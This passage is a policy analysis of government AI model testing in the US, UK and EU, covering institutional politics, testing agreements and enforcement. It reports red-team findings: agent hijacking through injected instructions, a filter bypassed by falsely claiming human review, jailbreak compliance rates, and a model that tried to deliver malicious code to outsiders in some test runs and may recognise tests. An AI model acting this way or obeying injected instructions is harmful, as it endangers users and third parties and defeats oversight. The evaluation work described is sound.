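In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. The administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing The Hill, attributes his removal to the White House.

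The department's account is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but gave no reason for the change.

A conflict of interest would have been a reasonable concern, because the centre tests Anthropic's models and those of its rivals, and a director who had just left the company might own its stock or share its view of which risks matter. Governments have ordinary remedies for this. A new official can sell the stock, and US ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. But there are so few frontier developers that a director who sat out every Anthropic test would miss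 a large part of the job.

The White House may instead have objected because it didn't trust anyone from Anthropic. If so, selling shares and sitting out tests wouldn't have helped Burns. The administration was in open conflict with the company, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. No public evidence shows which concern decided the matter.

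An official can make the two easier to tell apart by writing the conflict-of-interest rules before seeing any candidates' names and applying them equally to every company. A minister who then rejects someone who meets the rules at least has to give another reason.

Suspicion of company ties extends beyond this centre. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes a Biden adviser who brought in staff with ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor funded. Few people understand frontier models, so a government that hires such people should expect these stories. The British institute hired people from companies despite this risk, and its findings on Mythos 5 suggest that they can still judge companies harshly.

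Fall was a safer choice politically. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. But he resigned in July, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that, according to a Commerce official, the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, called Fall the next director and did not mention that the appointment was temporary.

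The department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. The department appears not to have named anyone since. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. A good candidate might hesitate to take a job that two people had left within four months.

### Keeping test results secret

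In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Publication was to pause while the government carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June on AI and security, which also set up voluntary testing before release. The centre could continue to test models and share its findings inside the government. Five months later, the Associated Press still described it as having stopped publishing.

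The administration's reason was national security. Officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and where its safeguards were weak. The executive order also directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

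Rivalry between agencies may have mattered too. Gizmodo reports that the Journal called the executive order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross, and that some officials thought it gave a new group work the centre was already doing. This complicates the theory, which treats the governor as one actor. The people who restrained the centre may have cared less about controlling its experts than about having their own agencies do the work.

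Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter dated 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid them. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The Associated Press reported that members of Congress were asking about the halt again in August.

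Budd's argument is mainly about competition with China. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When a government publishes the token limit it used in a test, any outside specialist can point out if the limit is too low. If the report is classified, only people with clearance can do this, and most of them work for the same government.

It can also leave companies to describe the government's findings. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that when the Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic's models at the end of June, the company announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but their reports were on hold, so outsiders had only the company's summary of their conclusions.

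A government can publish part of a test report and keep the rest secret. In April 2026 the British institute published Mythos Preview's success rates on hacking tests, from which ministers and businesses could learn a good deal without being shown how to carry out an attack. Instructions for getting around a safeguard are much more dangerous and should stay secret at least until the developer has fixed the problem. An official could decide which kinds of findings to publish before testing begins, when nobody yet knows whether the results will be awkward.

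### Reporting to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

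The White House argues that the centre was too far from the people making decisions. An official there told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer. PYMNTS's reporting gives this some support. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it didn't name the centre among the agencies involved. Even independent testers can't do much for policy if nobody consults them. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money than its current $10 million a year.

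Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please technology companies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed the testing centre's findings. But the centre no longer publishes them, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

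An elected government is entitled to direct its civil servants, and experts who answer to nobody would create a different problem. But when the arrangement is informal, outsiders cannot tell who directs what. If a White House aide asks a tester to soften a conclusion, the tester may not know whether the request is an order, and there may be no record of it.

The centre could also advise the White House without taking orders from it. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would include the centre's director in any interagency White House process on AI policy. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the president's science office, but the centre would stay inside NIST. This would deal with much of the coordination problem while keeping White House officials out of the testing.

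### Four safeguards

Four legal protections are worth considering. H.R. 9363, as its sponsors drafted it in June, is a useful comparison because it addresses all four, though often weakly.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What it would leave open | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Closing the centre by executive decision | Dismissals, secrecy and small budgets | Yes, for five years |
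| Fixed term for the director | Removal after four days | Resignations and long vacancies | No fixed term |
| Duty to publish | An indefinite halt to reports | Disputes over what must stay secret | Director may publish |
| Multi-year funding | Hiring freezes between annual budgets | Cuts by a later Congress | $20 million a year authorised for 2027–2032, but not provided |

A statute would have helped the institute most in early 2025, when its survival was in doubt. It would have helped less in 2026, because under H.R. 9363 the commerce secretary would still choose the director and could dismiss them. A statute is therefore not enough to secure independence, and it is not necessary either, since the British institute has none and kept publishing throughout 2026.

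A fixed term protects a director only if it limits the reasons for dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. Such limits might not survive in court, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president remove the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for specific reasons. But Congress has traditionally had more room to protect subordinate officials, and the centre's director would be one. A fixed term also wouldn't have kept Fall from resigning, so it would need to come with a deadline for filling vacancies.

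H.R. 9363 would let the director decide whether to publish evaluations, and the director might be reluctant to publish against the secretary's wishes. The bill would also keep secret any information a company gives the centre unless the company agrees to release it, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. Companies will share more on these terms, but they could argue that test results from a model they supplied also count as their information. The bill would need to state explicitly that the centre's own test results are not company information.

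Longer funding would help with hiring, since specialists are more likely to leave a company for a job that should still exist in three years. But H.R. 9363 wouldn't guarantee that funding. It would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, a small fraction of the number on the British institute's technical staff.

A duty to publish seems the most valuable of the four, because it would expose interference that the others might fail to prevent. A government could require a public summary within two months of a model's release, a written reason for anything withheld, and a full copy for a few legislators with security clearance. The minister's name should be on any decision to withhold. An official in another country could achieve much of this without a law by having the minister sign and publish such rules when the institute opens. A later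 minister could withdraw the rules, but would have to do so in public.

### Where the bills stand

Congress has considered giving the centre a legal basis since at least 2024. The House science committee approved a bill to do so that September, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The bill expired when that Congress ended. The companies' support suggests they see little threat in a voluntary tester with no power to regulate. They may also value an examiner whose approval customers trust.

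The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. According to committee records, it expanded the bill to include work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research autonomously. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered amendments to raise the funding to $100 million a year and remove the limit on experts, but withdrew both. Roll Call reports that he expected to have a better idea of the right amount once the bill was ready for the House floor.

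Other bills overlap with it:

- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Obernolte is also leading, would put the centre in law with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It would also override many state AI laws, which makes it more contentious. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that members introduced its audit and transparency rules for frontier developers as a separate bill in July.
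- The American Leadership in AI Act would also establish the centre within NIST. BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists it as in committee since 27 April.
- In the Senate, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a bill on AI standards and evaluation tools in February. The U.S. Senate (2026) text shows that it went to the Commerce Committee.

None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the bills to establish the centre appears to have become law by early December, and all expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters could still try to attach one to a larger bill. H.R. 9363 would amend a 2020 law that Congress passed this way, as part of the annual defence bill.

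## Negotiating tests before a model is released

Even a well-funded testing institute with a secure director can't test a closed model before release unless the developer gives it access. Developers in the United States and Britain give this access under voluntary agreements, and an official who wants the same access has to negotiate an agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, each a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and planned to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, points out that such memoranda aren't legally binding.

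CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 it also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported then that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. That is a lot of practice for a small team, but NIST didn't say how long the tests lasted or how many found a serious problem.

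Neither the centre nor the companies appear to have published the agreements. Outsiders know about them from announcements and the parties' accounts of their work together, which are enough to infer what a good agreement has to settle.

### The clauses

#### Which models

The 2024 memoranda covered "major new models", which leaves room for argument about what is major. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026 without a British test, is an example. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that it has the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.1 but lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. A company could describe such a release as a new model, a small update to Mythos 5 or a variant of another product, whichever suited it.

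The clause could cover any model that beats the last tested one by an agreed margin on a few standard tests, and any release that loosens the safeguards. This would be safer than relying on names and version numbers. The company should also confirm in writing that it is releasing the version the testers evaluated, because a model can improve a good deal in its last weeks of training.

#### How early and for how long

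A test of a nearly finished model comes closest to measuring what the public will get, but it leaves the company little time to fix problems. An earlier test leaves more time, but its results may be out of date by the time the model is released.

Testers can partly avoid this trade-off by starting on the safeguards, since a developer can build filters and monitoring before the model is ready. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May 2025, the British institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, the company strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly weekly until the release of GPT-5 in August. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. OpenAI concluded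 that ongoing testing can go deeper than a single test before release.

An official could therefore ask for continuous access to the safeguards and a guaranteed minimum period to test the nearly finished model. The minimum matters more than the maximum because a company racing a competitor will be tempted to send the model at the last moment.

#### What the testers receive

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers much more than an ordinary customer gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists some of what the company provided, and OpenAI's account has a similar list for UK AISI.

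| What the company provided | Company | How it helps testers |
|---|---|---|
| Models with safeguards reduced or removed | Both | They can measure what the model knows |
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Both | They can find flaws before release |
| Details of how the safeguards work | Both | They can aim at the likeliest weak points |
| Live scores from the filters | Anthropic | They can see how close an attack came to working |
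| The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | OpenAI | They can see why a monitor missed something |
| Some protections switched off, including account bans | OpenAI | They can attack one layer at a time |

A company could leave out any of these items without breaking a vaguely worded agreement. The official should list each one separately, so that both sides notice if one is missing.

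Companies have good reason to be careful with this material, because it would be very useful to a criminal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in government systems could make those systems a target. The agreement therefore needs rules on who may see the material and where the government keeps it. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

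Information also flows the other way. Microsoft announced that it and government scientists would develop shared datasets and procedures for testing its models, as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports. This should save the government work. But if the test questions get into a model's training data, even by accident, its scores may not reflect its general ability, so the institute should keep some of its questions private.

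#### Who may publish

The American and British institutes published their findings on OpenAI's o1 model, which they tested jointly before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives an overview and refers readers to a longer technical report. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency, so they did not require further publication. The US centre has published no evaluations since administration officials told it to stop in June 2026.

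A publication clause could give the company a week or two to point out errors and trade secrets, but no veto over the conclusions. It could also commit the government to publishing at least the fact that a test took place. Otherwise a company can advertise that the government tested its model, and nobody will know whether the test went well.

#### What happens after a bad result

According to NIST, one purpose of the 2026 agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements", so the company decides how to respond to a bad test result.

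A voluntary agreement can still include stronger commitments. The company could promise to answer each serious finding in writing before the release and, if it hasn't fixed the problem, to explain why it is going ahead. It could also name an executive who has the power to delay a release and whom the testers may contact directly. These promises would add very little work for a careful company. They would also give a minister something specific to ask about if a company ignored a warning and the model later caused harm.

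### A completed test: ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 is the best-documented example of an American test that led to a change. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product, operates a computer on a user's behalf, for instance to fill in web forms. OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access, which they used to learn how the system worked, and they attacked it after the release.

The team found two traditional security flaws. At first they thought other parts of the product's design would prevent an attacker from using either one. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had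 logged in. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

This is good evidence that government testers can find problems a leading developer has missed. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because the team attacked the product after it was public, although early access had given them a head start. It also shows little about how a company would respond to an inconvenient finding, because the fix took only a day.

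Nearly all the public details come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the companies improved their security as a result of the centre's work, but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for specifics. Anthropic's post is fairly candid. For example, it admits that testers could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text.

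### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the Trump administration added a second route for testing, led by different agencies. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full, works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking.
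2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

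The section also rules out using it to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. A developer can refuse to take part without breaking any rule, and one that does take part can release the model regardless of what the testers find.

The order limits the testing period to a maximum of thirty days but sets no minimum, so a company could offer three days and still be taking part. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Ending it then makes sense for security, since the partners could be attacked or could leak the model, but it means the government has to finish its tests earlier than the public release date suggests.

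The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, so the two routes complement each other if the agencies share what they learn. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role.

A good reason to keep the benchmark secret is that a developer that knew its contents could train a model to score just under the threshold. But secrecy also makes the process hard for honest companies to plan for. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that foreign companies may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. It also warns that companies can come to feel obliged to follow a voluntary process once enough of their competitors have joined.

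The Congressional Research Service identifies the opposite danger, that the process will catch too little. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. They finished on time, and on 4 August 2026 the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It decided not to publish the resulting framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had still not released it.

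Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from various agencies carry out the review. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and the government prefers versions close to release.

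The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which earlier proposals often overlooked. That restriction could discourage companies from taking part. Developers rely on their best models for their own research, so a company that lost access to one for a month would have a strong reason to ask for a shorter review.

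The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official defended the decision by saying the administration didn't have to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the nonprofit received 132 pages in September, nearly all of them redacted. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

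People who disagree about AI regulation have criticised the secrecy. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more federal oversight, argues that the work belongs in a civilian agency that the public can question. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

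The critics are right that the procedure should be public, even if the benchmark should stay secret. An attacker would gain very little from knowing how long a review lasts, which agency runs it or how a company can dispute a result. Smaller developers that weren't invited to the briefing need this information. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that such companies won't opt in to a framework they know so little about.

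Allied governments had the same problem. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear in August whether any of them would count as trusted partners. In September the White House asked that new models be kept from British testers, but it reversed that position in October. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said the British institute would keep its early access.

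### Tests that need no permission

A government doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

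DeepSeek couldn't refuse the test, limit it to a few weeks or ask for changes to the report. Anyone with enough hardware, including a sceptical official in another country, could also download the models and repeat the test. That matters because the results suited the government that published them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as evidence that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

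A serious drawback of these tests is that they usually begin when everyone else gets the model too. If testers find that an open-weight model is very good at breaking into hospital networks, the developer can't recall the copies. Testers also can't learn from the weights what filters the developer adds on its own website, or what the company knew before the release.

The August framework excludes open models and explicitly avoids restricting them once they are public. Nolan points out that this seems to exempt the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese ones that keep approaching the American frontier. The government may lose little information by exempting those, since Alibaba or DeepSeek would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to the NSA anyway. The greater loss may come from exempting American companies that publish weights. Some of them might have agreed to a review, which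 would have given defenders a few weeks to prepare before an irreversible release.

Officials can also pay for the public version of a closed model. This is useful for testing its safeguards, but a poor way to find out what the model could do if someone got around them.

### What tests can miss

Some dangerous behaviour is rare enough that a short test will probably miss it. If a model does something in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

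1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The British institute's investigation of the July incident gives a realistic value for *p*. In its simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 0.3% of runs. At that rate, testers would have these chances of seeing it:

| Runs | Chance of seeing at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| 17 | 5% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 300 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

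The test that went wrong in July averaged about seventeen runs per model. The calculation is rough, since a behaviour may be common in one kind of task and absent from others. But it shows why finding nothing in a test may mean very little, particularly for a model that millions of people will use.

Extra computing power can't fully make up for a short testing window, because testers also need time to learn how a new model works, which tools suit it and why it fails. Testers who skip this stage will underestimate the model however many times they run it. A short window therefore limits how much of a model's capability testers can elicit, most of all when the model is very different from its predecessors.

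The choice of test matters too. Ticong reports that Anthropic's assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from about 80% with Mythos 5. The British institute's figures for attacks on outsiders were 0.3% with Mythos 5.1 and 60% with Mythos 5. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different things, so both sets of figures may be correct, and the newer model behaved better in both tests. But an official who saw only the British figures might think the problem had almost gone, while one who saw only Anthropic's would still be quite worried. Anthropic cautioned that its test doesn't predict behaviour in the real world.

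An agreement cannot stop models from recognising tests, but access to a model's reasoning helps testers notice when this happens. The agreement should therefore list that access too.

### Do agreements free a government from dependence?

A testing agreement gives a government knowledge it would otherwise lack. It also builds competence, because staff who have tested dozens of models can use the same skills on an open-weight model or a public product. Those skills give the government a better fallback if it later fails to reach an agreement.

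But early access ends when the company stops cooperating, so officials cannot rely on it as part of their fallback for that situation. Ticong notes of Mythos 5.1 that testers who get a model late can still find problems, but they miss the period when the company can change the safeguards before launch.

Companies will more often cut back in small ways, which are harder to object to. A model might arrive a week later than usual or without the filters' scores. Each change might have an innocent explanation, such as a rushed launch or a new security policy. The official should record what each company provided for each test, because a gradual decline is easy to miss from one release to the next.

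The US government's other powers may make voluntary testing less voluntary. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department effectively took Anthropic's two best models off the market in June 2026, then let the company provide one of them to more than 100 trusted American organisations before lifting the restrictions. Forlini reports that the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

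The other companies may have learned from Anthropic's experience, but OpenAI had been submitting models since 2024, so its cooperation in July isn't strong evidence of a change. Companies can also have their own reasons to welcome federal testers. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national regime. That would presumably be easier for the company than following different rules in each state.

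A government without such powers can at least make withdrawal visible by publishing a list of each company's major releases, with the date government testers received each model or a note that they never did. The list would require no technical expertise and reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Journalists reported the news about Mythos 5.1 from unnamed sources, but with a public list, anyone could have learned it on the day of the release.

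Publicity works only on companies that care about it, though, and they will care less when a rival is about to overtake them. A government needs legal powers if it wants to be sure that it can get access to a model for testing, or stop a release after a bad result.

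## Putting legal powers behind a code: the European Union

The European Union has powers of this kind, although most take effect only after a model's release. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice details how to meet them. A company can legally refuse to sign the code, but it must still obey the Act.

### What the law requires and what signing gains

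The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the basic duties. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm; report serious incidents; and keep the model secure. The article is only a few lines long and doesn't specify how many attempts an evaluation needs or when a remaining risk is small enough to accept.

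The code's safety and security chapter provides much of the detail. A signatory writes a framework for managing risk, tests its model against that framework and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. By the time it releases a new model, it must send the Commission's AI Office either a full report or an interim one, with the full report following within 15 working days. It must also report incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

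Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the office that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A common set of commitments also spares the office's staff from judging every developer's approach from scratch.

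### How the code was drafted

The AI Office chose thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the code. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly a thousand people registered to take part in the autumn of 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

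Developers couldn't veto the text, but they had their own workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies better access than civil society had. The chairs had good reason to meet the developers, since only they could explain which tests were practical on a model nobody else had seen. The office also needed the companies to sign the code, which gave the companies leverage that a university researcher with an equally good argument didn't have.

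The drafts were public, so outsiders could follow the changes. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved that risk to an optional list, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act called the change dangerous and undemocratic. The final code restored part of what they wanted. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A defender of the narrower list could reply that other EU laws already deal with discrimination, so the change isn't clear evidence that companies had captured the process.

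The rule on outside testing has bigger gaps. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for evaluators and couldn't find any. An office without good testers would mostly have to accept the developer's view of whether a model is as safe as the earlier one. The public sees less than the office does, since companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this helps to manage the risks.

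Even so, the code is far more demanding than the American accord of 2026. The Act is an obvious explanation, because a company that quit the drafting would still have been subject to it. But the chairs also knew the subject very well and didn't work for the companies, so the code can't show whether legal power or expert drafting mattered more.

### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025.

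Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The code does contain much that the Act doesn't mention, because its purpose is to add detail, and a company that dislikes the detail may comply in another way. xAI objected mainly to the copyright provisions, so the safety commitments were not the obstacle for at least one developer. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

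A government with only a voluntary code could have done little about Meta's refusal to sign except criticise it. In the EU, Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI and has to work out for itself how to prove it meets them.

### The powers since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. That year is a fair test of how firms treat a legal duty with no penalty. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their training data, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed ones.

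The office has had all the powers in this table since 2 August 2026. The European Commission confirms them in its official guidance, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a piece for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, matches them to the articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs to use the power well |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | People who know what to ask for and can spot what is missing |
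| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Testers, computing power and secure facilities |
| 93 | Require a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Evidence that would survive a court challenge |
| 101 | Fine a company | Proof of a breach, which may be as simple as a missed deadline |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure therefore sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Refusing a request for information is punishable on its own, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

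The office plans to use these powers sparingly. Its first choice is a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff and a company discuss the company's risk management. The European Commission expects these talks to continue or intensify, with the formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

A developer doesn't need a licence from the office to release a model, and the Act generally applies only once the developer offers the model in the EU. The office can demand access to a model already on sale, which the British institute can't do, but it has no general right to test the model for a month beforehand.

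The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June, left these powers in place. It mainly delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay didn't directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

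The package did give the AI Office more to do. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now has sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. These would include a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before enforcement began.

### The people who have to use them

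A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety team at 36. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

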